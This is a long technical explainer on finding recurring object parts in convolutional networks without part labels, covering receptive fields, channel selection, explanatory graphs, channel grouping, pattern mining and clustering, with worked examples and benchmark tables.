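# Finding recurring object parts in convolutional networks without part labels

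## What a part pattern is and where it is looked for

Part discovery is the computer vision task of finding the recurring parts of an object across many photographs in which nobody has marked those parts. Given several thousand pictures of birds, a part discovery method should produce one function that scores high on heads, another that scores high on legs, and so on. Many of these methods use a convolutional neural network, a program that sorts images into classes by passing them through successive layers of small learned filters. Engineers usually train such a network on class names alone, but some of the numbers inside it rise whenever a certain part, such as a bird's head or a car's wheel, is in the picture. The methods use those numbers to find parts.

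Parts matter most where whole objects look alike. In *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*, Wah, Branson and colleagues note that even expert bird watchers can hardly tell some pairs of species apart, including many sparrows. The bird attributes they collected mostly concern the colour, pattern or shape of a single part, such as the belly. Fine-grained recognition is the task of telling apart closely similar classes like these within one macro-category, the broad kind (birds, cars) to which every image belongs. Parts also let a person check a classifier. In *PDiscoNet* (2023), van der Klis, Alaniz and colleagues argue that if the map that usually marks a bird's head marks the feet in one photograph, there is reason to distrust the classifier's answer.

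People can mark parts by hand, but it takes a lot of labor. For the bird dataset, five crowd workers per image judged the position of 15 body parts in 11,788 images, or about 884,000 separate judgements, and clicking a point is easier than outlining a part. For *PartImageNet*, He, Yang and colleagues (2021) wanted parts outlined pixel by pixel, so they needed a team of annotators, a second group to inspect samples of the work and a third to review most of the finished images. The labor involved limits how many kinds of objects part datasets cover. According to *PartImageNet++ Dataset* (2026), most keep to one domain such as cars or humans, and the broadest earlier collection of everyday objects covered 158 categories.

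Researchers tried to learn object parts without part annotations before deep networks. Constellation models, from around 2000, described an object as a set of small image patches and a probability distribution over their relative positions. Hand-designed detectors picked out the patches. In *Unsupervised Learning of Models for Recognition* (2000), Weber, Welling and Perona clustered the patches into candidate parts and then learned the distribution of their relative positions. In *Object Class Recognition by Unsupervised Scale-Invariant Learning*, Fergus, Perona and Zisserman combined shape, appearance, occlusion and relative scale in one probabilistic model.

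### From a photograph to a grid of feature vectors

As an example, we can give a photograph of a sparrow on a branch to the network VGG19. In *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition*, Simonyan and Zisserman (2014) trained VGG19 to sort images into 1,000 classes. In *PARTICUL*, Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues (2022) later used a version of it to find parts of birds and cars.

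The photograph enters the network at 224 by 224 pixels, with three colour values per pixel. A filter in the first layer is a block of 3 × 3 × 3 weights. At each position in the image, the network multiplies each weight by the value beneath it, adds up the products and replaces a negative result with zero. The results form a 224 by 224 grid called a channel, which records one learned filter's response across the whole image. The first layer has 64 filters, so it produces 64 channels, which become the input to the second layer. After every two or four of these convolutional layers, a pooling step keeps only the largest number in each 2 × 2 block, which halves the height and width. Four pooling steps reduce 224 to 14.

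The last convolution outputs a feature map of 14 rows, 14 columns and 512 channels. Each channel is a 14 by 14 grid that shows where in the photograph one filter responded. The 512 channel values at a single grid position form a feature vector. The photograph therefore yields 196 feature vectors, with a few over the sparrow's head, a few over its tail and many over leaves.

After this grid, VGG19 has a fifth pooling step and three fully connected layers, which turn the grid into class scores. Part discovery drops these and keeps the backbone, the pre-trained network that turns an image into a feature map. A backbone is frozen if its weights are left unchanged. A frozen backbone always produces the same 196 vectors from the same photograph, so any pattern that a method finds among them was there before the search began.

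How much of the photograph lies behind one feature vector? The region of the input image that can influence it is its receptive field. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, derive its width for a network in which the layers simply follow one another:

$$r_0 = 1 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} (k_l - 1)\prod_{i=1}^{l-1} s_i$$

Here $k_l$ is the width of the filter or pooling window in layer $l$, and $s_i$ is the stride of layer $i$, the distance between neighboring window positions. In VGG19 every convolution has $k=3$ and $s=1$, and every pooling step has $k=2$ and $s=2$. The product of strides doubles after each pooling step, so late layers widen the field much faster than early ones. Up to the 14 by 14 grid, the sixteen convolutions add 236 pixels and the four pooling steps add 15 to the initial single pixel, giving a width of 252.

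| Convolutions in VGG19 | Grid | Channels | Pixels between neighbouring positions | Width of receptive field in pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 224 × 224 | 64 | 1 | 5 |
| 3–4 | 112 × 112 | 128 | 2 | 14 |
| 5–8 | 56 × 56 | 256 | 4 | 48 |
| 9–12 | 28 × 28 | 512 | 8 | 116 |
| 13–16 | 14 × 14 | 512 | 16 | 252 |

A field of 252 pixels is wider than the photograph, so the four vectors in the middle of the grid can draw on every pixel of it. Even a corner vector can draw on 134 of the 224 pixels in each direction. Pixels near the centre of the field have more influence than pixels at the rim because more paths through the network connect them to the feature vector. Luo, Li and colleagues showed in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) that the influence approaches a bell curve and that the effective field takes up only a fraction of the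 theoretical one. A feature vector thus mostly describes what is near its own position, and it is reasonable to draw the 14 by 14 grid over the photograph as squares of 16 pixels, although a vector can also contain information from outside its square.

### What makes a pattern a part pattern

A part pattern is a channel, a combination of channels or a direction in feature space that responds to the same object part across many images. One formula covers all three. Write $F_{h,w,c}$ for the value of channel $c$ at row $h$ and column $w$, and choose a weight $k_c$ for each channel:

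$$s_{h,w} = \sum_{c=1}^{512} k_c \, F_{h,w,c}$$

If one weight is 1 and the others are 0, the pattern is a single channel. If several weights differ from 0, it is a combination of channels. And since the weights form a list of 512 numbers, just as a feature vector does, they also pick out a direction in the same 512-dimensional space, and feature vectors that point that way score high. The function that computes the scores is a part detector, and the 196 scores for one image, laid out on the grid, are its part map. (Some detectors, that of van der Klis and colleagues for instance, score each feature vector by its distance from a reference vector instead of by a weighted sum.)

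Suppose the map for the sparrow peaks in the fourth row and fifth column, over the head. This alone means little, because any set of weights produces a map with a maximum somewhere. The pattern counts as recurring if the peak follows the head through the next few thousand photographs, moving to the lower right, for example, in one where the bird is bending down to feed.

A discovered part, which a method has found, need not match an annotated part, which people have marked and which serves only for evaluation. A discovered part also has no name until someone interprets it. Xu-Darme and colleagues did not know in advance which part each of their detectors would detect. They looked at the highlighted regions afterwards and judged that one of them was "probably" a leg detector. Several of their detectors clustered around the bird's head, where a person might have marked one part. Annotated parts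 can also be arbitrary. He and colleagues counted a mammal's horns as part of its head, and they concede that no clear rule can fix where a head stops and a body starts. A poor match may therefore result from a problem with either the discovered part or the annotation.

### What "unsupervised" covers

Methods for learning parts differ in the labels they need. Fully supervised methods train on marked part locations. Weakly supervised discovery uses the class label of each image, such as the bird species, but no part annotations. Unsupervised discovery uses the images alone.

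Usage in the literature is looser than this. *Parsing Objects at a Finer Granularity* (Zhao, Li and Tian, 2022) surveys work on outlining parts in which weak supervision often means keypoints or body poses, which somebody also had to mark. Other methods need no part annotations but do need the object separated from its background. One of the methods that van der Klis and colleagues compare with their own was trained with such foreground masks. Comparing two "weakly supervised" or "unsupervised" results therefore requires first checking which labels each method used.

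Even in the strict sense, "unsupervised" describes only the discovery step. Before fitting any detectors, Xu-Darme and colleagues started with a backbone trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, 1.3 million of which Simonyan and Zisserman used for their own networks. The ImageNet classes include many kinds of bird and car, so those labels may well have helped to produce the filters that later respond to heads and wheels. Xu-Darme and colleagues nonetheless describe their setting as fully unsupervised. When they trained the backbone further on bird species or car models for comparison, they called the result weakly supervised. In effect, they distinguish labels from the dataset under study from labels from elsewhere. That distinction is sensible for a practitioner, since a new collection of images then needs no labelling, but it does not support the stronger claim that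 parts emerge from images alone. Testing that claim requires a backbone trained without labels, such as DINO, a transformer network that van der Klis and colleagues include in their comparison.

A second difficulty with pre-training is that the backbone may have trained on some of the test images. Caltech warns on its page for the bird dataset that some of the photographs are also in ImageNet, and He and colleagues took all of PartImageNet's images from ImageNet.

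### Four image collections

Most of the evidence on part discovery comes from a handful of datasets, and each dataset's annotations limit what experiments on it can show.

CUB-200-2011 contains 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, about 60 for most species. Papers often shorten the name to CUB or CUB-200, although CUB-200 was originally the name of an earlier edition with roughly half as many images per species. Each photograph comes with a bounding box around the bird, 312 yes-or-no attributes and labels for 15 body parts. Each part label records a point, the median of the positions that five workers chose, and whether the part is visible. Researchers can use the points to test whether a discovered head is in the right place, but not whether it has the right extent. The usual split is 5,994 images for training and 5,794 for testing.

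Stanford Cars has no part annotations. Krause, Deng and colleagues, in *Collecting a Large-Scale Dataset of Fine-Grained Cars*, gathered 16,185 photographs from the web and had workers draw a bounding box around each car. They began with 197 classes, but the version in circulation has 196, with 8,144 training and 8,041 test images. Each class is typically a make, model and year, such as the 2012 Tesla Model S, according to TensorFlow's dataset catalogue. Unless someone adds part annotations, a "wheel" detector can only be checked on this dataset by looking at the pictures.

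CelebA is a collection of celebrity faces. MMLAB's *Large-scale CelebFaces Attributes (CelebA) Dataset* page lists 202,599 images of 10,177 people, each image with 40 yes-or-no attributes and five landmarks. *A Jointly Learned Deep Architecture for Facial Attribute Analysis and Face Detection* (2017) names the landmarks as the two eyes, the tip of the nose and the corners of the mouth, so there is no landmark to compare with a discovered part that covers hair or an ear. The images come in a raw version and an aligned and cropped version. Alignment puts the eyes in nearly the same place in every picture, so a detector that always pointed there, regardless of the image, would look accurate. Van der Klis and colleagues trained on 45,609 unaligned images, less than a quarter of the collection.

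PartImageNet is the only one of the four datasets that mixes macro-categories. It has 24,095 images from 158 ImageNet classes, which He and colleagues sorted into 11 groups such as quadrupeds, snakes, cars and bottles. All classes in a group share one short list of parts. Quadrupeds have head, body, foot and tail, and cars have body, tyre and side mirror. The objects in 118 of the classes are non-rigid, mostly animals. He and colleagues left out photographs with hidden parts or more than one suitable object, so the images are tidier than ordinary photographs. The dataset also has 111,960 pixel-level masks, each outlining one part, which can be used to test whether a method finds a part's extent as well as its position. Patterns that recur across a whole training set are harder to find when its classes vary, as they do here, and *Interpretable Out-Of-Distribution Detection Using Pattern Identification*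 (2023) confirms this difficulty. The name PartImageNet, too, can refer to different subsets of the data. Van der Klis and colleagues, for example, used 109 of the 158 classes, with 14,876 images for training and 1,664 for testing.

### The order of work

The first step in finding parts is to choose a method, which depends mainly on which labels are available and whether the backbone may change. The second is to check that the images share parts the method could find. The discovered parts then need to be evaluated, against annotated parts where these exist and by eye where they do not. Only after that is it safe to use them to separate similar classes, explain a classifier's decision or notice that a part is missing. Researchers have often skipped the evaluation. In the earlier work closest to their own, Xu-Darme and colleagues found no separate evaluation of the part detectors. That work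 reported only the accuracy of a classifier built on top of the detectors, which depends heavily on how the classifier is designed.

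## Selecting single channels that act as part detectors

The simplest part detector is a single channel, which needs no further training. The last convolutional layer of VGG19 has 512 channels, but most are poor part detectors, so the task is to choose which to keep.

### How many channels respond to a part

Earlier researchers had looked at a few strong responses and concluded that convolutional networks learn object parts. In *Do semantic parts emerge in Convolutional Neural Networks?*, Gonzalez-Garcia, Modolo and Ferrari (2016) measured the extent to which this was true. They studied AlexNet, an older network with 256 channels in its fifth and last convolutional layer. Their version was trained on ImageNet and then trained further to detect 20 kinds of object.

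Their first test used PASCAL-Part, a dataset in which people have outlined object parts. They drew a box around each outline and kept 105 parts from 16 object classes. Every local maximum in a channel counted as a detection. The receptive field around a maximum is usually much larger than the part, so they fitted a linear regression for each channel-part pair to shift and resize the detection box. A detection was correct if its intersection over union (IoU) with an annotated box was at least 0.4. IoU is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. They scored each channel by average precision (AP), which runs from 0 to 100 and falls when the detector misses parts or produces false detections.

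They also tried sets of channels, pooling the detections of every channel in the set. They searched for the set with the highest AP using a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly recombines and mutates the best candidates.

| Part | AP of best single channel, layer 5 | AP of best set found | Channels in the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person's head | 58.2 | 58.2 | 1 |
| Cat's head | 53.9 | 59.1 | 10 |
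| Cow's head | 24.6 | 41.7 | 34 |
| Aeroplane's body | 29.3 | 46.3 | 49 |
| Horse's ear | 6.1 | 6.6 | 4 |
| Person's foot | 1.6 | 2.6 | 6 |
| Mean of 105 parts | 19.0 | 24.2 | 18.8 |

A single channel can detect a person's head, detecting a cow's head takes a few dozen channels, and a person's foot has no usable detector. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues counted a part as emerging if its best set of channels exceeded 30 AP, and 34 of the 105 parts did. The best set always scored at least as high as the best single channel, so at most 34 parts can have a single channel above 30 AP. For 71 parts, some set found more than half of the instances, but many of these sets also fired on other things.

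These figures come from favourable conditions. The network was given only cropped objects from images it had trained on. Without the box regression, the mean for single channels drops from 19.0 to 6.1. Large parts scored higher than small ones (the correlation between size and AP was 0.7). The small parts that scored well, such as bicycle wheels and people's heads, were ones the network relied on to recognise the object.

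The second test measured what share of channels respond to any part, annotated or not. For each of the 256 channels and 16 classes, an annotator looked at the ten images with the strongest responses and judged whether the highlighted areas showed the same thing in at least seven. On average over the classes, 7% of channels responded to a part, 3% to background such as grass, and 10% to something else, often a colour, a texture or a piece of a part. Most of the rest matched nothing the annotators could identify.

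By this human test, 59 of the PASCAL-Part parts emerged, compared with 34 by AP. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues attribute the difference to the human test using only each channel's ten top-ranked images. Those ten can all show wheels even if the channel also fires on doors and shadows in the next thousand. Anyone who judges a channel only by its strongest responses, as many papers do, will therefore overrate it.

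*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) compared channels with a wider vocabulary of 1,197 labelled concepts, from colours to whole scenes, of which 234 were parts. For each channel, it kept the positions with the highest 0.5% of values, enlarged the result to the size of the image and computed its IoU with every concept over the whole dataset. A channel counted as a detector of its best match if the IoU exceeded 0.04, which is a low threshold. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) broke down the results for an AlexNet by layer. People could interpret 194 of the 256 channels in the last convolutional layer, but only 16 of those represented parts, compared with 114 for whole objects. The third and fourth layers had 13 and 17 part channels, and the first two had none. The 16 part channels make up 6% of the last layer,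 which is close to the 7% above, but the two figures are only loosely comparable because the 7% is an average per object class.

Few channels are good part detectors, but single channels are still a much better place to start than random directions in feature space. Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation to the feature vectors, which turned each channel into a mixture of all 256. A later layer can undo the rotation, so the network loses no ability to classify, yet the number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%. The experiment counted all concepts together and did not test carefully chosen directions. The sets in the table show that a well-chosen group of channels can beat any single channel.

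### Locating a channel's pattern in the photograph

A channel gives only a rough position. In the last pooling layer of AlexNet it is a 6 by 6 grid, so each cell stands for a square of about 38 pixels. Simon, Rodner and Denzler (2014), in *Part Detector Discovery in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, got a finer position from the gradient. They added up all values of channel $c$ and calculated how strongly the sum depends on each pixel $I_{x,y}$:

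$$m^{(c)}_{x,y} = \frac{\partial}{\partial I_{x,y}} \sum_{h,w} F_{h,w,c}$$

A large absolute gradient at a pixel means that a small change to that pixel would change the channel's output a lot. The resulting map has the same resolution as the photograph. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients during training, computes the whole map in one pass if the channel's outputs at the 36 grid positions are summed first. Computing a separate gradient for each position and adding up the absolute values would take 36 passes. Summing first could let positive and negative gradients cancel, but each grid position mostly depends on its own area of the image, and the cancellation was negligible in a small set of experiments.

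Simon and colleagues still needed part annotations to choose channels. For each annotated bird part, they chose the channel whose location in the gradient maps was closest to it across the training images. On new photographs from CUB-200-2011, the chosen channels' locations were off from the annotated points by an average of 17% of the diagonal of the bird's bounding box. The error was 36% with a network trained only on the bird photographs, so the useful channels depend heavily on pre-training on the much larger ImageNet dataset.

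### Keeping channels that hold a stable arrangement

In *Neural Activation Constellations*, Simon and Rodner (2015) selected part-detector channels without using part annotations. They reasoned that the peaks of a head channel and a tail channel should keep roughly the same arrangement whenever birds are in the same pose, while a channel for leaves will peak anywhere. The idea goes back to the constellation models of around 2000, but in this method the network supplies the detectors, so the method only has to select among them.

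For image $i$ and channel $c$, the pixel where $|m^{(c)}_{x,y}|$ is largest gives a location $\mu_{i,c}$, with both coordinates scaled to lie between 0 and 1. In a colour photograph, the method first adds the absolute maps of the three colours. If the map is zero everywhere, the channel has not fired and the part counts as hidden. Each image also has a root point $a_i$, an unknown reference position on the object. The model is star-shaped: every part has an expected offset from the root, and there are no direct ties between parts. Because a car from the front shows different parts than a car from the side, the model allows several views, each with its own channels and offsets. Fitting it means minimising

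$$\sum_{i}\sum_{v}\sum_{c} s_{i,v}\, b_{v,c}\, h_{i,c}\, \lVert \mu_{i,c} - a_i - d_{v,c} \rVert^2$$

The vector $d_{v,c}$ is the offset of channel $c$ in view $v$. The other three factors are each 0 or 1. The factor $s_{i,v}$ is 1 if image $i$ is assigned to view $v$, and each image has exactly one view. The factor $b_{v,c}$ is 1 if channel $c$ is selected for view $v$, and each view must have exactly $M$ channels. The factor $h_{i,c}$ is 1 if channel $c$ fired in image $i$. The sum adds up the squared distances between each selected channel's peak and its predicted position, which is the root plus the offset.

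No formula gives all the unknowns at once, but each is easy to find while the others stay fixed. Simon and Rodner begin with every root at the centre of its image and with random views and selections. They then repeat four updates until the selection stops changing:

1. The offset $d_{v,c}$ becomes the average of $\mu_{i,c} - a_i$ over the images of view $v$ in which the channel fired.
2. Each view adds up the squared errors of every channel and selects the $M$ channels with the smallest totals.
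3. Each image moves to the view that fits it with the smallest error.
4. The root $a_i$ becomes the average of $\mu_{i,c} - d_{v,c}$ over the selected channels that fired in the image.

No update can increase the sum, but the procedure may settle on a poor solution, depending on the random start. Simon and Rodner therefore run it five times and keep the best result.

To illustrate the selection step, suppose we have three images of one view with the roots already in place. The table gives the position of each channel's peak relative to the root.

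| Channel | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Average offset | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.20, −0.10) | (0.22, −0.12) | (0.18, −0.08) | (0.20, −0.10) | 0.0016 |
| B | (0.30, 0.40) | (−0.20, 0.10) | (0.10, −0.30) | (0.07, 0.07) | 0.37 |
| C | (0.35, 0.30) | did not fire | did not fire | (0.35, 0.30) | 0 |

Channel A stays within about 0.03 of its average offset, as a head detector might. In image 2, it is off by 0.02 in each direction, which adds 0.02² + 0.02² = 0.0008 to its total error. Channel B's location varies widely across the picture, and its total error is more than 200 times as large, so the method selects A.

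### Channels that rarely fire

The method is biased toward channels that rarely fire. It sums a channel's error over only the images in which the channel fired, so of two equally erratic channels, it prefers the one that fires less often. Channel C fired once, so its average offset equals its only observation and its error is zero. If the view has room for one channel, the method selects C over A. A channel that never fires also has zero error. The choice of view has the same bias, since selected channels that don't fire in an image add nothing to that image's error.

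The flaw enters through a simplification. Simon and Rodner start from a probability model in which the peak of a selected channel follows a normal distribution around its expected position, with variance $\sigma^2$, and the peak of any other channel may lie anywhere with equal probability. Written out in full, the cost of one visible detection is

$$\frac{\lVert \mu_{i,c} - a_i - d_{v,c} \rVert^2}{2\sigma^2} + \log(2\pi\sigma^2)$$

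They take $\sigma$ to be the same for all parts and drop the second term as though it were a constant. But the term occurs once per visible detection, and the number of detections depends on which channels the method selects. For small $\sigma$ the term is negative, so it favors channels that fire often. With $\sigma = 0.1$, restoring it subtracts about 0.055 from the squared error for each image in which a channel fires. The totals become −0.16 for A, −0.06 for C and 0.21 for B, so A has the lowest total, as it should.

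The problem is worst when there are few images. By default, Simon and Rodner fit a separate model for each class, with five views and ten channels per view. CUB-200-2011 has about 30 training images per species, which leaves around six per view, so a channel that fires once or twice can easily look stable. (Fitting by class also uses the class labels, so the discovery is weakly supervised, despite the "unsupervised" in the paper's title.) The method later limits the damage by counting how many images use each channel and passing only the ten most used to the classifier. Rare channels are unlikely to survive that count, but they may already have displaced better ones within a view. A reimplementation should restore the missing term or require a minimum number of images per channel. Dividing the error by the number of images is not enough, because a channel with zero error on a single image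 would still have an average error of zero.

Even so, using the selected channels raised accuracy on the bird images from 71.9% to 81.0% with VGG19. The gain was much smaller on Caltech-256, which contains many kinds of objects. Accuracy does not show whether each channel had found one part.

### Several parts in one channel

Simon and Rodner say their method is currently limited by its assumption that one channel corresponds to one part. Their earlier work with Denzler had already given reason to doubt this. They looked for the best channel for each of the 15 annotated bird parts and ended up with only five channels, one of which served the beak, crown, forehead, both eyes, nape, throat and breast. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues found a channel that mixed parts across object classes, responding to wheels on cars, legs on cows and paws on cats.

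If a channel responds to both the head and the neck of a horse, its highest peak may move from one to the other between photographs. A method that keeps only this peak will then discard the channel as unstable, even though both responses were reliable. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2018) address this in *Interpreting CNN Knowledge Via An Explanatory Graph* by splitting each channel into several part patterns.

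Each node of the explanatory graph stands for one part pattern in one channel. For VGG-16, the graph covers four convolutional layers of 512 channels each. Zhang and colleagues give each channel 40 nodes in the two lower layers and 20 in the two upper ones, for a total of 61,440 nodes. Every node below the top layer has 15 edges to nodes in the next layer up. An edge means that the two patterns tend to occur together and at a steady displacement from each other.

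Fitting starts at the top layer and works down. The method treats a channel as a cloud of points, with more points where the channel's value is higher, and explains the cloud as a mixture of normal distributions, one per node. An additional component absorbs points that fit no node. What distinguishes this from ordinary clustering is that the centre of each distribution moves from image to image. If $\mu_V$ is the usual position of node $V$, its expected position in a given image is

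$$\mu_V + \frac{\sum_{V'} (p_{V'} - \mu_{V'})/\sigma_{V'}^2}{\sum_{V'} 1/\sigma_{V'}^2}$$

where the sums run over the 15 connected nodes $V'$ in the layer above, $p_{V'}$ is where the method located each of them in this image, and $\sigma_{V'}^2$ is the variance of its edge. In words, if the connected nodes have all shifted to the left of their usual positions, the method looks for $V$ further left too. The connected nodes do the work of the root point in the star model, except that their positions are already known when the method reaches the lower layer.

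For each layer, the method alternates 20 times between adjusting the usual positions $\mu_V$ and choosing the 15 connections that best explain the training images. To locate a node in an image, it multiplies the channel's value at each grid position by the probability of finding the node there, then picks the position with the largest product. Two nodes of the same channel share the same channel values, but they can be matched to different peaks because their usual positions differ.

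Zhang and colleagues first tested whether nodes detect the same place on an object more consistently than channels do. They measured the distances from each detection to the annotated head, back and tail of the bird, and computed how much these distances varied between images. For VGG-16, the average standard deviation was 6.4% of the image diagonal for nodes and 14.0% for whole channels. These figures come from the 20 highest-scoring images for each pattern, so they may be too favorable, as may the results from the annotators' ten images.

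The second test was to locate an animal's head after seeing only three annotated examples. For each example, the method selects the nodes that score highly near the annotated head, which for birds means a tenth of all nodes. In a new image, it estimates the head's position from the positions of these nodes. The table gives the average distance between the estimated and true positions as a fraction of the object's size, so lower is better.

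| Method | CUB-200-2011 | PASCAL-Part, six animals | ImageNet animals, 30 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanatory graph | 0.086 | 0.177 | 0.125 |
| Part patterns mined with the help of part annotations | 0.092 | 0.177 | 0.134 |
| Linear classifier on image patches | 0.312 | 0.244 | 0.184 |
| Channel selection of Simon and colleagues | 0.233 | 0.260 | 0.225 |

The most important result is in the second row, where patterns found without part annotations did as well as patterns that an earlier method had mined with them. Whole channels did much worse, perhaps partly because examples were scarce and Simon and colleagues had designed their selection for a fully annotated training set. The survey *Visual Interpretability for Deep Learning* (Zhang and Zhu, 2018) puts the improvement over the next-best method at about a third, which fits the ImageNet animals but understates the result on birds.

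The graph models where the centre of a part lies, not how large the part is, so a small distance does not mean that the method has found the part's extent. In *Explanatory Graphs for CNNs*, a longer version of the work, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018) also counted how often the predicted head box reached an IoU of 0.5 with the annotated one. On PASCAL-Part it did so in 20.3% of cases, compared with 15.5% for the best competitor, a standard object detector. On cows, the graph scored 8.2% and the detector 18.7%.

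The graph also needs more preparation than channel selection does. Zhang and colleagues cropped every object with its annotated bounding box and trained the network further to tell the animal from background, so the method requires boxes, though not part labels. They also guess the number of nodes per channel in advance, so a channel with two real patterns still gets 20 or 40 nodes. The fitting depends on stable positions, so it has little position information to use when a channel responds to a texture such as fur, which can occur anywhere on the animal. Zhang and colleagues concede that such texture patterns remain difficult to separate.

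## Combining channels by clustering, pattern mining and factorisation

Some parts, such as a cow's head, have no good single-channel detector, and Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues needed part annotations to choose sets of channels for these parts. Several methods combine channels without such annotations. Channel grouping sorts channels by where they peak, and pattern mining counts how many of them fire at the same position. Clustering, matrix factorisation and sparse autoencoders search the feature vectors for combinations of channel values that recur from image to image.

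### Grouping channels by where they peak

Zheng, Fu and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Multi-Attention Convolutional Neural Network for Fine-Grained Image Recognition*, built a network called MA-CNN that classifies birds, cars and aircraft by their parts. It starts from a grouping of the backbone's channels. For each channel $c$, the method finds the position $(x_{i,c}, y_{i,c})$ of the highest value in every training image $i$ and joins these coordinates into one long list:

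$$t_c = [x_{1,c},\, y_{1,c},\, x_{2,c},\, y_{2,c},\, \dots,\, x_{n,c},\, y_{n,c}]$$

With the 5,994 training images of CUB-200-2011, each channel becomes a list of 11,988 numbers. A clustering algorithm then groups channels with similar lists. *Unsupervised discovery of Interpretable Visual Concepts* (2023) uses k-means, which starts with a chosen number of random centres, assigns each list to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its lists, and repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing.

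Suppose we have two photographs and three channels. Channel A peaks at (4, 5) in the first photograph and (10, 11) in the second, channel B at (4, 6) and (10, 12), and channel C at (9, 2) and (5, 3). The squared distance between the lists of peak positions for A and B is 1 + 1 = 2, and between those for A and C it is 34 + 89 = 123. A and B therefore form a group, perhaps for the head, while C stays separate.

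The output is one part detector per group, with a weight of 1 for the group's channels and 0 for all others. MA-CNN starts from these weights and trains them further with the class labels.

K-means assigns every channel to a group, including the many that respond to no part. A channel whose peak position varies at random is, on average, closest to a centre that hardly moves. Such channels therefore tend to collect in one group whose centre stays near the middle of the picture, which can look like a very stable part. A channel that is zero everywhere has no peak, but common software returns the first grid position for it, so silent channels all appear to peak in the top left corner. A reimplementation should remove silent channels before clustering and check that each group's position moves with the object.

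The representation causes two other failures. The lists record where a channel peaks but not what it responds to, so clustering will probably merge the channels for the beak and the eye, because these parts are always close together. A channel that responds to several parts can also join only one group.

### Mining positions where many channels fire

Pattern mining was originally a way to analyse shopping baskets. A transaction is one customer's basket, an item is a product, and the support of a set of items is the share of baskets that contain the whole set. In an example from *Mining Mid-level Visual Patterns with Deep CNN Activations* (2015), two items appear together in four of five transactions, so their support is 0.8. *Mid-level Deep Pattern Mining* (2014) had already applied the technique to network activations, partly because it can handle millions of transactions.

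The results depend on what plays the role of the basket. If each image patch is a basket and its active channels are the items, a frequent set is a group of channels that often fire together. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Part Mining for Fine-grained Image Classification*, turned this around. (They are not the group behind the explanatory graph.) In their method each channel is a basket, and the grid positions where it is active are the items. A frequent set is then a group of positions where many channels fire together. The method treats each image separately:

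1. A frozen VGG-16 processes the photograph at 448 by 448 pixels. The last convolutional layer gives 512 channels of 28 by 28 positions. The pooling step after it gives another 512, which the method enlarges to the same size.
2. The method averages all positive values and marks the positions in each channel that exceed this average.
3. The Apriori algorithm finds the frequent sets. It starts from single positions and adds to them, since a set can only be frequent if all its subsets are. For birds the minimum support is 0.07, so a position must be active in at least 72 of the 1,024 channels.
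4. The method keeps the largest connected region of frequent positions and discards isolated ones as background. Each remaining position gets the number of channels that fire there, which produces a "support map".
5. K-means divides the region into four clusters, using each position's two coordinates and its count. The method crops a square around each cluster centre.

The output is four squares per image. K-means numbers its clusters arbitrarily, so square 1 may show the head in one photograph and the tail in the next, and a classifier for "part 1" would be trained on a mixture of parts. To match the squares across images, Zhang and colleagues average the feature vectors inside each square and cluster the averages from all training images into four groups with spectral clustering, which groups items by their pairwise similarities. For CUB-200-2011, they cluster 23,976 squares. Two squares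 from the same bird can still end up in the same group. The feature vectors come from a network trained on the dataset's class labels, so only the localisation is unsupervised.

A more basic weakness is that the support map records how many channels fire at a position but not which ones. A head and a foot can have the same value, so the map is better at separating the object from the background than at separating parts from each other. K-means will also divide any region into four, even if the bird's tail is hidden behind a branch. With a ResNet-50 classifier, adding the four parts to the whole image and a crop of the object raised accuracy on birds from 84.4% to 85.4%, but that gain could also come from showing the classifier the bird at a higher magnification.

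### Clustering feature vectors into visual concepts

*Unsupervised learning of object semantic parts from internal states of CNNs* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) clusters feature vectors directly. It pools the vectors from all images before clustering, so a cluster has the same meaning in every image and clusters don't have to be matched across images afterwards.

Wang and colleagues start with images of one object class, such as cars, with a bounding box for each object. They crop the objects, run them through a frozen VGG-16 and randomly sample feature vectors from all grid positions. They scale each vector to length 1 and cluster the vectors with k-means++, a version of k-means that spreads out the starting centres. The initial number of clusters equals the number of channels, which is 512 in the layer they used most. They then merge similar clusters, leaving 176 to 257 per object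 class, and call each remaining cluster a visual concept.

To detect a visual concept in a new image, the method measures the distance from each feature vector $f$ to the cluster centre $m$. Since $f$ has length 1,

$$\lVert f - m \rVert^2 = 1 + \lVert m \rVert^2 - 2\sum_{c} m_c f_c$$

Only the last term differs between positions, so ranking positions by their distance to the centre is the same as ranking them by a weighted sum of channels, with the centre's values as weights. Without the scaling, the clusters would depend on the length of each vector as well as its direction. Wang and colleagues found that the scaling was critical for clusters but made little difference for single channels.

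They tested the detectors on annotated keypoints of cars, such as wheels and headlights. A detection counted as correct if it was within about 56 pixels of the keypoint, which is lenient for crops whose short side is 224 pixels. The table gives the mean average precision over seven keypoints, on a scale from 0 to 100. For each keypoint, they used the annotations to pick the best channel or cluster.

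| Detector | Mean AP on car keypoints |
|---|---|
| Best single channel of 512 | 38 |
| Best of 64 clusters | 40 |
| Best of 256 clusters | 45 |
| Best of 176 clusters, after merging | 45 |
| Best of 512 clusters | 48 |
| Linear classifier trained on the keypoints | 58 |

Even 64 clusters did slightly better than 512 channels, so the advantage does not come from having more candidates. But someone without annotations would not know which cluster to pick. The clusters' weaker responses are also more consistent than those of the channels. Wang and colleagues judged by eye that about 70% of the visual concepts were visually tight, compared with about 30% of the channels.

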